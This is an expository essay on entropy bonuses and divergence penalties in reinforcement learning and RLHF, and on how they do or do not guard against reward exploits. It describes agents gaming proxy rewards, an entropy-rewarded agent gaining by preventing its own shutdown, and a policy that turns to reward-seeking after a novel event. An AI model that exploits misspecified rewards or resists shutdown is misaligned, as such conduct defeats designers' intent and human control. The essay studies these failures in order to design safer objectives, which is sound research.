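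### Robust for which reward?

Eysenbach and Levine warn that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is not robust for the reward function the agent trains on, a warning that seems to contradict their own theorem.

One reason lies in how they define the robust set. They use entropy itself instead of the divergence from the uniform policy, which leaves out the factor 1/n. At α = 1 the adversary's limit becomes

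$$\sum_i e^{r_i - r'_i} \leq 1$$

The guarantee does not cover the original rewards, because with r′ = r every term is 1 and the sum is n, which breaks this limit. No term can exceed 1, so the guarantee covers only altered rewards that are at least as high as the originals. In the two-armed example, the guaranteed value is 2.31, but the softmax policy earns only 1.73 from the original rewards.

Strangely, this definition also makes the robust set shrink as α rises, as if a more random policy were less robust. The paper's appendix points this out, yet the main text recommends a larger α for more robustness against changed dynamics.

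Brekelmans and colleagues resolve both problems by restoring the factor 1/n. This lowers every altered reward in the set by α log n, which brings the original rewards into the set and makes the set grow with α. The lone exploit stays outside the set. The correction lets designers compare the guarantee with the reward they wrote, but it doesn't make any agent safer, because the softmax policy is the same under either definition.

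The warning matters more when the environment may change. To get a guarantee for a reward r under altered dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine train the agent on a more pessimistic reward, which is the logarithm of r divided by the number of steps, plus the entropy of the next state. Taking the logarithm changes behaviour drastically. Suppose two actions in a one-step task are worth 100 and 50 and lead to equally predictable results. With α = 1, an agent trained on the raw rewards practically never takes the worse action. An agent trained on their logarithms takes it one time in three, because the probabilities are then proportional to the rewards. The theorem applies to this second, much more random agent. Computing the pessimistic reward also requires knowing how unpredictable each state is, which Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge will usually be hard.

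### What the experiments tested

Most of the experiments changed the agent's surroundings. In one, Eysenbach and Levine trained a robot arm to put a peg into a hole, with and without an entropy bonus, and then searched for the worst direction to move the hole. Both agents succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved by 1.5 or 2 cm, only the agent with the bonus still succeeded, and beyond that neither did. The agent without the bonus always took the same route to the hole, while the other had learned many.

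A navigation experiment tested whether adding noise to an ordinary policy would work as well as an entropy bonus. The agent had to pass heavily penalized red regions and then cross open ground, where the researchers later placed an L-shaped obstacle. The agent trained with the entropy bonus behaved almost deterministically near the red regions and more randomly afterwards, and it often got around the obstacle. The ordinary agent always hit it. Adding random noise got the ordinary agent past the obstacle but also pushed it into the red regions. An entropy bonus can therefore put randomness where it loses the least reward, but only as measured by the reward used in training. If that proxy had left out the penalty for the red regions, the agent would not have learned to be careful there.

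These benefits required a large α. In a task where an arm pushes a puck to a goal, agents trained with various values of α all did well when nothing disturbed the puck. When the researchers moved it partway through, only the agent with the largest α coped with bigger displacements. On a standard benchmark that changes the masses of a robot's parts, an agent with a large α did at least as well as two methods designed for such changes. What counts as large depends on the scale of the rewards. The agent that avoided an obstacle in the pushing task used α = 0.01, while one that pressed a button used α = 10.

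The test closest to misspecification used four simulated control tasks and measured each agent's reward under the worst alteration in the robust set. Agents with and without the entropy bonus both earned high ordinary rewards, but only those with the bonus did well in the worst case. The worst altered reward is r − log π, and its average is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. The maximum-entropy agent is trained to maximize essentially this quantity, so the test shows only that the training works and that the ordinary agent doesn't maximize entropy by accident, not what happens when the reward contains an exploit.

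The 2019 experiment has the same limitation. Eysenbach and Levine ran ten small problems with five arms each and drew the worst-case rewards from the theorem's robust set. The maximum-entropy agent achieved the best possible worst-case reward. *Fictitious play*, a standard method in which two players repeatedly respond to each other's past behaviour, failed unless it could observe the rewards of arms it hadn't chosen. The softmax policy is therefore an efficient way to solve this game, but the game's rules came from the theorem rather than from errors that designers make.

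### Fitting the reward to known errors

Designers who can list the possible true objectives can choose a training reward to suit them. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any set of candidate rewards, some training reward leads a maximum-entropy agent to the policy with the best worst case over the whole set. Their simple proof uses the reward log π*, where π* is that policy, to make the agent adopt π*. This is of little practical help because writing the reward requires already knowing π*.

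They also give an approximate method that searches for a training reward whose robust set contains all the candidates, alternately adjusting that reward and the softmax policy. On ten problems with five arms and five candidate rewards, this method achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, while choosing arms uniformly at random achieved 60%. Another simple rule, which assigns each arm its lowest reward among the candidates and maximizes the result, achieved only 56%. In the earlier example with two readings of an instruction, that rule picks C, even though a coin toss between A and B is better.

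Here the designers encode what they know about possible errors in the training reward, and the entropy bonus then produces a suitably randomized policy. Like the mixed policies of Syed and Schapire, this policy does not protect against exploits the designers did not account for.

### Entropy over states, and bad luck

In the state-entropy version that Ashlag and colleagues analyse, the adversary has to balance its cuts and raises across states instead of actions. The limit on the adversary averages over states, and n becomes the number of states. With no allowance, the robust set still excludes the case where a single state is overrated.

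They also work out the set at the extremes of α, for an adversary with allowance ε. As α approaches zero, the adversary can lower no state's reward by more than ε. As α grows without limit, it can make any change that lowers the unweighted average reward over all states by at most ε. With an allowance of 0.11, it can then lower the reward of one of 1,000 states by 110. But an agent with such a large α visits all the states almost equally often, so it loses little at the bad state and has mostly stopped pursuing its task.

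In practice designers stay far from that extreme. Ashlag and colleagues chose the largest entropy coefficients that lowered performance on the original task by less than 5%. In a robot-pushing task they also raised the coefficient further, and success on the blocked version improved before levelling off. The 5% limit is sensible when the original reward is right, but if the reward contains an exploit, performance on the original task is the proxy score, and the limit may leave the agent with too little randomness to avoid the exploit.

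State entropy is also harder to measure. Halving the error in an ordinary average takes four times as many runs, but for a common estimator of state entropy in D dimensions it takes about $2^D$ times as many, or 64 times as many in six dimensions. When Ashlag and colleagues used too few runs in the robot-arm test, the agent lost robustness, but its performance on the original task barely changed. Designers therefore wouldn't notice the loss unless they tested the agent under changed conditions.

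For changed dynamics, they prove that no entropy bonus can exactly match the worst case over any set of alterations. If every state pays the same reward, the agent earns the same total whatever the dynamics, so a term representing the harm from changed dynamics would have to be zero. An entropy bonus depends only on the policy and the original dynamics, so it doesn't vanish when the rewards are constant. It can still provide a lower bound on performance, as in Eysenbach and Levine's theorem.

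Their last negative result is about bad luck rather than wrong rewards. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while action B gives 101 or −99.2 with equal probability, for an average of 0.9. An agent that maximizes expected reward always takes A. With an entropy bonus and α = 1, the agent takes B 47.5% of the time because the averages are so close, and it gets −99.2 in nearly a quarter of its decisions. The average over its worst 10% of outcomes drops from 1 to −99.2. Moving B's two rewards further apart around the same average can make this drop arbitrarily large without changing the policy. Ashlag and colleagues prove that such a task exists for every positive α, whether the bonus rewards action entropy or state entropy. An ordinary maximizer also ignores risk, and would always take B if B averaged 1.1. But the entropy bonus makes the agent sometimes choose the risky action even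 when the safe one has the higher average.

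## What an agent does when it is rewarded for entropy

In a single decision, an entropy bonus only spreads the agent's probability over more actions. In a task with many steps, the agent collects the bonus at every step, so it can also earn more by choosing which situations it gets into. It maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r_t + \alpha H_t\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward at step t, $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy in the state the agent has reached, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight. A point of entropy bonus counts exactly as much as a point of task reward. If the agent can gain more of the first by giving up some of the second, it will.

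### What it is worth to carry on

Suppose an agent has ten idle actions at every step, which earn nothing and change nothing. An eleventh action finishes the task, pays R and ends the run. With α = 0.2, an agent that chooses evenly among the ten idle actions earns 0.2 × log 10 = 0.46 per step. With γ = 0.99, doing this forever is worth

$$\frac{0.46}{1 - 0.99} \approx 46$$

The bonus stops when the run ends, so the agent avoids finishing a task if the reward R is below about 46. With R = 40, the softmax policy finishes with a probability of about one in 14 trillion at each step. With R = 50, the probability is 19%, so the agent still idles for several steps on average before it finishes. The designers created this exploit when they added the entropy bonus as a safeguard.

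The incentive to idle grows with the agent's patience. Idling is worth 46 at γ = 0.99 and 460 at γ = 0.999. The incentive also grows with the number of available actions, even if they are useless. At γ = 0.99, idling is worth 14 in a room with two idle actions and 92 in a room with 100 buttons that do nothing. The agent would give up as much as 32 points of task reward to be in a room with ten idle actions instead of two.

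Switching the agent off also ends the entropy bonus, so an agent that can prevent shutdown gains about 46 points by doing so, even though nobody put self-preservation into its objective.

### Penalizing distance from uniform behaviour

A penalty for KL divergence from the uniform policy removes this particular incentive. With n actions, the penalty equals α(log n − H), so an agent that acts completely at random receives neither a penalty nor a bonus. Idling forever is then worth 0, so any task with a positive reward is worth finishing. With R = 1, the agent has a 13% chance of finishing at each step and takes about eight steps on average.

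In a single decision, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty lead to the same policy because they differ only by the constant α log n. Over many steps, an agent with the entropy bonus receives α log n more than it would under the KL penalty for each step it keeps the run going, and this difference is larger in states with more actions.

The penalty applies to every precise choice the agent expects to make later, so the agent prefers situations where it can act more randomly.

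### Two places to put entropy

The standard maximum-entropy algorithm, *soft actor-critic* (SAC), has two parts. The critic estimates the long-run value of each action, and the actor holds the policy and shifts it towards actions with high estimates. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) points out that SAC uses entropy in both parts, with different effects.

An entropy term acts as a reward when it is included in the critic. An action's estimated value then includes the entropy the agent expects to have later, so the agent plans for it. If the term is only in the actor, it just regularizes the policy update. It spreads probability over actions with similar values in the current state, but actions get no credit for leading to states where the agent can be more random.

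Yu and colleagues first compared the two uses on a chain of five positions. The agent started at the left end and lost 0.05 per step until it reached the right end, where the episode ended. At each step, it chose a number between −1 and 1 and moved right only if the number was at least 0.8. A uniform choice over this range has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. With α = 0.2, the agent therefore received a bonus of 0.14 per step for acting at random, more than the 0.05 it lost.

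With α fixed at 0.2, SAC made almost no progress in training because its policy avoided the right end of the chain. Two variants learned to reach it. *SACLite* removes entropy from the critic but keeps it in the actor, and *SACZero* subtracts the running average of the entropy reward, so that a typical step earns no bonus. All three methods succeeded when reaching the right end no longer ended the episode.

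The same problem appeared in a more realistic task, where a simulated two-legged robot earned up to 300 points for walking to a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell, which ended the episode. One SAC agent learned to do the splits and stay there, so it collected entropy bonuses until the episode reached its 1,600-step limit. SAC automatically lowered α during training, but the agent kept doing the splits long after the bonus had become very small.

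The bonus can also make an agent end a task that it ought to continue. For continuous actions, a uniform choice over a range of length L has entropy log L, which is negative when L is below 1. An agent that chooses between −0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of at most −1.6, so the bonus reduces its total reward at every step. Changing the units in which the designers measure an action can therefore change whether the agent continues.

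Yu and colleagues then tested the methods on many simulated control tasks. SACLite generally did as well as SAC or better. In two robot-arm tasks, SAC did much worse even though the tasks had no ending that the agent could postpone. One possible reason is that the entropy reward keeps changing as SAC adjusts α, which makes values harder to learn. Another is that the reward distracts the agent from the task. SACZero removes the first problem but not the second, and it still did worse than SACLite on some tasks.

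SACLite, which removes entropy from the critic, was not noticeably less robust than SAC in a version of Eysenbach and Levine's obstacle test. It averaged 9.68 points, and SAC averaged 9.46, but this was a single task. The robustness theorem for many steps applies to an agent that maximizes the whole sum of rewards and entropy, so it does not cover SACLite.

### When the right action is a precise one

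An entropy reward can mislead an agent even if every run has the same length. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the agent makes two decisions, each time choosing a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its second number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it gets −1 whatever it chooses.

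The agent should go to the good state and choose carefully. But there it has to stay within a range of length 0.2, so its entropy is at most log 0.2, or −1.61. With α = 1, the good state is therefore worth 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. In the bad state, the agent can choose uniformly over the whole range, so that state is worth −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. The agent prefers the bad state because the 2.3 points of entropy it gains there outweigh the 2 points of reward it loses.

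After discounting, the exact softmax policy chooses the bad state 57% of the time. SAC chose it almost every time because its policy was a single bell-shaped curve, which settled in the middle of the half of the action range that leads there. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty would not help, because both states have the same range of actions and the change lowers both values by the same 0.69. If entropy is used only in the policy update, the values are 1 and −1 before discounting, and the agent chooses the good state 88% of the time.

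Zhang and colleagues generalize this example into a theorem. For any state in a task with continuous actions, one can insert extra states after it that make the maximum-entropy agent follow any policy at that state, including the worst one, without changing the ordinary optimal policy. Doing this throughout a task makes the agent behave as badly as possible everywhere. The theorem shows that there is no general limit on the damage, but not that such states are common, since they are constructed for the proof.

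The experiments give some idea of when the problem occurs in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used method that they ran without an entropy term. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a realistic four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better in three other tasks, including one where PPO got stuck in front of a wall that the agent had to get around.

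At one point in the vehicle task, the car was about to leave the path, and only a small range of steering and braking would bring it back. SAC rated other actions more highly because its policy was expected to be more random once the car was off the path, which would earn more entropy reward. A second critic, trained on the same experience without counting entropy, identified the right action. SAC's experience therefore contained enough information to choose correctly, but the entropy reward changed how it ranked the actions.

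They then modified SAC to use the second critic wherever the two critics disagreed strongly, which corrected most of the driving and flying errors. They don't propose this as a practical method, because comparing the critics properly requires estimates over the whole range of actions. The task rewards in these tests were correct, so the results measure how much an entropy reward hurts task performance, not whether it protects against an exploit.

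### Entropy as the whole objective

The effect of an entropy bonus on an agent is clearest when the task reward is removed altogether. In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour could come from a *causal entropic force*. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes this force as driving a system towards nearby states with more available paths into the future. In simulations, the force produced behaviour that looked intelligent, such as balancing a pole.

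Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objects that the theory can't explain the simpler examples. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same entropy wherever the system is, so every starting point has the same path entropy and the force is zero. Walls that absorb the system could make a difference, but in the published examples everything bounces off the walls. Variables the observer can't see might explain the more complicated examples, though not the pole. Kappen also notes that path entropy becomes infinite in continuous time. A relative entropy would avoid this, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify what it should be relative to.

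Kappen's objection doesn't apply when some states leave an agent fewer choices than others. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) proposes the *maximum occupancy principle*, a theory of animal behaviour in which an agent maximizes only the entropy of its future actions and, optionally, of the states that follow. In a dead state the only action is to stay there, so the entropy is zero forever. With nine actions, α = 1 and γ = 0.99, being alive is worth up to 220 and being dead is worth 0. The researchers describe this as a built-in survival instinct.

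In one test, an agent rewarded for entropy moved around a grid of four rooms with food in the corners. It lost one unit of energy per step and died when it had none left. When its energy was high, it wandered through all four rooms, and when it was low, it went to the food with little or no randomness. In another test, a simulated mouse lured a cat round an obstacle and then reached the food that the cat had been blocking. The mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas one rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits.

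A four-legged robot trained with SAC and no task reward learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump, because a fall ended the run. With limited energy, it first walked straight to food and then explored the area around it. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that such agents look goal-directed because they weigh entropy over the long term against entropy at the next step. Survival is still only a means to more varied behaviour. In a task with a pole on a moving cart, the agent rewarded for entropy swung the pole about and went close to the edges of the track, while the agent rewarded for staying alive kept the pole nearly upright.

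The survival drive depends on how the designers count actions. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues replaced entropy with the KL penalty, life and death were both worth 0, and the agent moved at random until it soon died. But they point out that the drive returns if the divergence is measured from the same fixed list of actions in every state, including dead ones. In the worked case, a finished agent whose only remaining action is "do nothing" would then be penalized 0.48 per step for not using the other ten, or about 48 in total. Designers who use a KL penalty to remove the survival drive therefore have to check how their program treats states with fewer actions.

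Rewarding state entropy adds a different problem. In a version of the four rooms, one room moved the agent to a random neighbouring square whatever it did. The agent spent more time there as the weight on state entropy increased. Making later steps count more reduced the room's attraction, because the agent couldn't reliably get food from there.

### Keeping the randomness without the incentive

The table gives the calculated probability of finishing at each step in the worked case, where ten actions are idle and one finishes the task. The first three rules use α = 0.2.

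| Rule | Task pays 1 | Task pays 40 | Task pays 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus at every step | practically 0 | practically 0 | 19% |
| KL penalty from uniform | 13% | 87% | 92% |
| Entropy only in the policy update | 13% | 67% | 74% |
| Best action, replaced by a random one 10% of the time | 91% | 91% | 91% |

With *a fixed entropy target*, SAC's designers choose an average entropy, and the algorithm raises α during training when the policy is less random than that and lowers it when the policy is more random. The agent still plans for entropy at the current α. In the worked case, α would have to fall to about 0.004 before a task with a reward of 1 was worth more than idling. Yu and colleagues note that with a high target, α may never fall far enough. Even with a low target, the agent can spend a long time learning the wrong behaviour first, as the walking robot did. Zhang and colleagues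 found that automatic adjustment helped SAC in some of the tasks that needed precision, but SAC still didn't beat PPO.

*Entropy only in the policy update* stops the agent from planning for entropy. The agent finishes tasks and values a state only by the task reward it expects from there. It also doesn't foresee that one route will let it vary its behaviour more safely than another, so it is less deliberate about where it acts randomly. Some algorithms may not need even this much entropy. In tests on Atari games, *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) found that several new variants of the algorithm still performed well with entropy removed from both the policy update and the value estimates, although the standard version for discrete actions did not. Taking ten policy-update steps at a time instead of one also kept the variants' policies more random, even without a reward for entropy.

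*Randomness added after planning* gives the agent no reason to seek entropy either. The agent works out the best action for the task, and a separate rule sometimes replaces it with a random one. The rule does this just as often where a mistake is dangerous, which is how added noise pushed Eysenbach and Levine's ordinary agent into the red regions. Designers can reduce this problem by making the planner account for the noise, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did for the agents they rewarded for staying alive. These agents planned around their own randomness but placed no value on it. In the four rooms, one that took a random action 45% of the time survived as long as the entropy-seeking agent, but it spent most of its time near one source of food.

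These remedies remove the exploit that the bonus creates, but not exploits in the task reward. If the finishing action in the worked case were an exploit with a proxy reward of 40, the agents in the last three rows would all take it within two steps on average. The agent with the full entropy bonus would avoid it, but only because this exploit ends the run.

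## How to measure distance from a trusted policy

An entropy bonus rewards random behaviour everywhere, even where a task needs precision. Designers who trust a base distribution π₀ can instead penalize the agent for moving away from it. With KL divergence as the measure and β as the weight of the penalty, the agent maximizes its expected reward minus β times the divergence. Its best policy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

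where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows, training with this penalty amounts to matching a whole distribution, not finding one best output. An agent that copies the base policy pays nothing, so it can be precise wherever the base policy is.

In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, the agent gives A 77% of the time, B 19% and C, the exploit, 4%. Average acceptability is 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the unoptimized generator and 0.62 for an entropy bonus with the same coefficient. If the designers lower β to 0.005, the agent gives C 69% of the time and average acceptability falls to 0.55. A penalty's effectiveness against a rare exploit depends on its weight and on how it measures distance.

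### One exploit, three measures

Suppose the base policy takes an exploit once in a billion decisions. A new policy takes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. The KL divergence is

$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.15$$

in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. The exploit has become ten million times likelier, but KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 16, and gives it a weight of 1%.

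*Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself under the new policy and subtracts 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)} - 1$$

Here it is about 100,000. A probability-ratio cap considers only the largest ratio, which is ten million.

A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by 1/q, so its KL divergence is log(1/q). The divergence is 0.15 nats at q ≈ 0.86, where the quantilizer discards the worst 14% of the base distribution and takes the exploit at most 1.16 times in a billion. The table sets each limit so that this quantilizer just meets it. The last column gives the largest possible gain in standard deviations, assuming that proxy scores are normally distributed under the base policy.

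| Limit | Highest possible chance of the exploit | Largest gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at most 0.15 | 1 in 100 | 0.55 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 0.16 | 1 in 78,000 | 0.40 |
| No action more than 1.16 times likelier | 1 in 860 million | 0.26 |

The stricter measures reduce performance, but the proportion lost shrinks under stronger optimization. In the table, the ratio cap allows about 47% of the gain possible under the KL limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 and gains 2.67 standard deviations, which is 88% of the 3.03 possible at that divergence. A KL limit of 4.6 would also allow the exploit 25% of the time, compared with once in ten million for the quantilizer.

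Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, place the three measures on one scale, the *Rényi divergence* of order k. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of one plus chi-squared divergence, and as k grows without limit the measure becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. For orders above 1, the policy with the highest proxy reward within a given limit normally drops every action that scores below some threshold t. It multiplies the base probabilities of the others by an amount proportional to

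$$(r(a) - t)^{1/(k-1)}$$

The multiplier rises linearly with the score at order 2 and exponentially under a KL limit. As the order increases, the exponent approaches 0, so every action above the threshold gets nearly the same multiplier, as in a quantilizer.

### How much harm can a limit let through?

A ratio cap limits a policy's average hidden harm to 1/q times the base policy's average. For chi-squared divergence, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound for any error f:

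$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\right| \leq \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f^2]}$$

This bound depends on the average squared error under the base policy, so rare, large errors count for more. The corresponding bound for KL divergence depends on the average of $e^f$, which a single large error can dominate.

If the one-in-a-billion exploit does 1,000,000 units of harm, its average harm under the base policy is 0.001 and its average squared harm is 1,000. The average of $e^f$ has more than 400,000 digits. Under the limits in the table, the maximum expected harm is 0.0012 with the ratio cap, 13 with chi-squared divergence and 10,000 with KL divergence.

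### Heavy-tailed errors

Language-model developers commonly use a KL penalty in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the language model's outputs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward model's score as the true value plus an error. They find that whether the penalty can make up for these errors depends on how often the base policy produces outputs with extreme errors.

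A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-sx}$ for every positive s. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose a reward above x has probability 1/x³ under the base policy. Rewards above 1,000 then have a one-in-a-billion chance, and raising their probability to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. Since these rewards average 1,500, the policy's average reward rises by about 15. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to 0.1% produces a divergence of only 0.03 nats and adds about 1,500 to the average. The agent can therefore gain more reward with less divergence by favoring rarer, higher rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy exceeds any chosen average reward while staying within any chosen KL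 limit.

If the true value is light-tailed, a policy very close to the base policy in KL divergence must have nearly the same average true value. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value gains nothing. This is called *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Despite the name, such a policy is about as good as the base policy. But if the true value is also heavy-tailed, almost anything can happen, including unlimited harm, according to a reply to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post about the result.

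Light tails prevent this runaway growth. If rewards under the base policy are exponentially distributed with an average of 1, no policy with a KL divergence of at most 0.15 nats from it can average more than about 1.65. When the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the policy's average true value indefinitely.

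Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption. They describe a proxy whose error averages zero at every level of quality but is nonzero only for outputs of ordinary quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary outputs with positive errors, so stronger selection eventually stops helping, even though the errors are light-tailed.

They also study an agent that draws at random from the outputs above a proxy threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's average true value falls back to the base policy's as the threshold rises. A quantilizer loses its benefit in the same way as q approaches 0. According to the forum post, the gain in true value stays positive if the cap on the ratio is fixed.

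A ratio cap also keeps the average proxy reward finite whenever the base policy's average reward is finite. A chi-squared limit guarantees this only if the variance of the base policy's reward is also finite. The guarantee holds when the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, but fails when the chance is 1/x^1.5, because the variance is then infinite.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with about 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, but Starling's results for random sequences were ambiguous.

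Since random samples rarely reach the extremes, the researchers also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but the chat model's probability of writing it was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. This is strong evidence against an easy heavy-tailed exploit of Starling, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Even if the rewards are light-tailed, their errors could still depend on quality.

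One commenter on the forum post doubted that a heavy-tailed exploit could go unnoticed, because an agent would normally have to encounter the extreme rewards during training, where they would stand out. An author accepted the point and changed a claim that detecting such a policy could be "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining worry was that future agents might learn from simulations that people can't inspect.

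A bounded reward solves the tail problem more directly. If all scores lie within a range of width B, the best KL-penalized policy makes no action more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. With B = 10 and β = 1, the probability of the one-in-a-billion exploit stays below one in 45,000. But bounding the reward can introduce a new error. For example, if a trading agent's rewards are clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one can get the same score, so the agent has no reason to distinguish them.

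Zhang and colleagues tested changing the penalty instead. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model's scores and judged the results with a stronger reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which kept the ranking but exaggerated the extremes. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty as the policy moved away from its starting point, whereas they typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

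In a second test, the policy attacked a reward model by sending it tokens that did not have to form meaningful text. The KL-penalized policy kept gaining reward after its scores from an independent model had started to fall, while policies with penalties of orders 2 and 4 plateaued.

However, every penalty had a weight of 1, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. The higher-order penalties were therefore at least as strong for the same policy, and some of their advantage may have come from strength alone. The accompanying theorem limits how far the proxy reward can rise but doesn't guarantee any gain in true value.

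### Distance between the situations that policies reach

In a task with many steps, designers must also decide whether to compare the policies' actions or the situations they lead to. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend comparing *occupancy measures*, the share of time a policy spends in each state or each state-action pair. They measure the difference with chi-squared divergence. For quantilal policies, Kosoy also compares shares of time but uses the largest ratio between the two policies' shares.

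They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r in the situations the base policy visits. Let $\tilde G$ be a new policy's gain in proxy reward and G its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$G \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

When the proxy and the true reward are both standardized under the base policy, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with variance 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two. Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

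For a single decision with normally distributed proxy scores and r = 0.8, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.80. This guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. At q = 0.1, the proxy gain rises to 1.75, but the divergence rises to 9 and the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.06.

The designers need to know the correlation, r, and a rare disaster can make their estimate badly wrong. Suppose r is 0.8 and the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 when we leave out a one-in-a-billion exploit that does 1,000,000 units of harm. Including the exploit raises the standard deviation to about 32 and lowers r to about 0.025. A sample of a million actions would almost certainly miss the exploit and still give an estimate of about 0.8.

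Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on five tasks. A traffic controller was meant to reduce commuting times, but its proxy reward was average speed, so the controller learned to block highway on-ramps to keep traffic on the main road flowing freely. A pandemic simulator's proxy left out the political consequences of restrictions, and an insulin controller's proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. In a small grid, a robot that was meant to water tomatoes could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared watered. The fifth task was RLHF, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward.

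The insulin task shows how comparing actions can fail. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy looks similar at each step, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs on four of the tasks. Higher scores are better, and traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
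|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

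Comparing the situations policies reach (their occupancies) instead of their actions made the biggest difference in the insulin task, where the choice between KL and chi-squared divergence mattered little. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone scored best, at −10.24. For RLHF, modeled as a single decision, comparing actions and comparing occupancies are equivalent. The chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 there and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

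Each result uses the best penalty weight for that method, which designers could not identify without the true reward. Chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of weights, but they are harder to apply to occupancies because designers have to train a second network to estimate the divergence.

### When the trusted policy is a learned copy

So far the base policy has been one that designers trust. In practice it is usually a model trained to imitate people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to the model without staying close to the people. If people never take an action but the model gives it a small probability, an agent that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people.

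They prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that predicts people well has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. If the variant is 20 bits longer, its initial weight is about a millionth of the original's. Training data can't lower that fraction, because the two programs make the same predictions until the event. An agent that switches to reward-seeking when the event occurs adds only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to its distance from the imitator, however long it continues.

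More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. Limiting *total variation*, which adds up the changes in probability, would be even worse, because an agent could move 1% of its probability to an exploit, even one that the base policy never takes.

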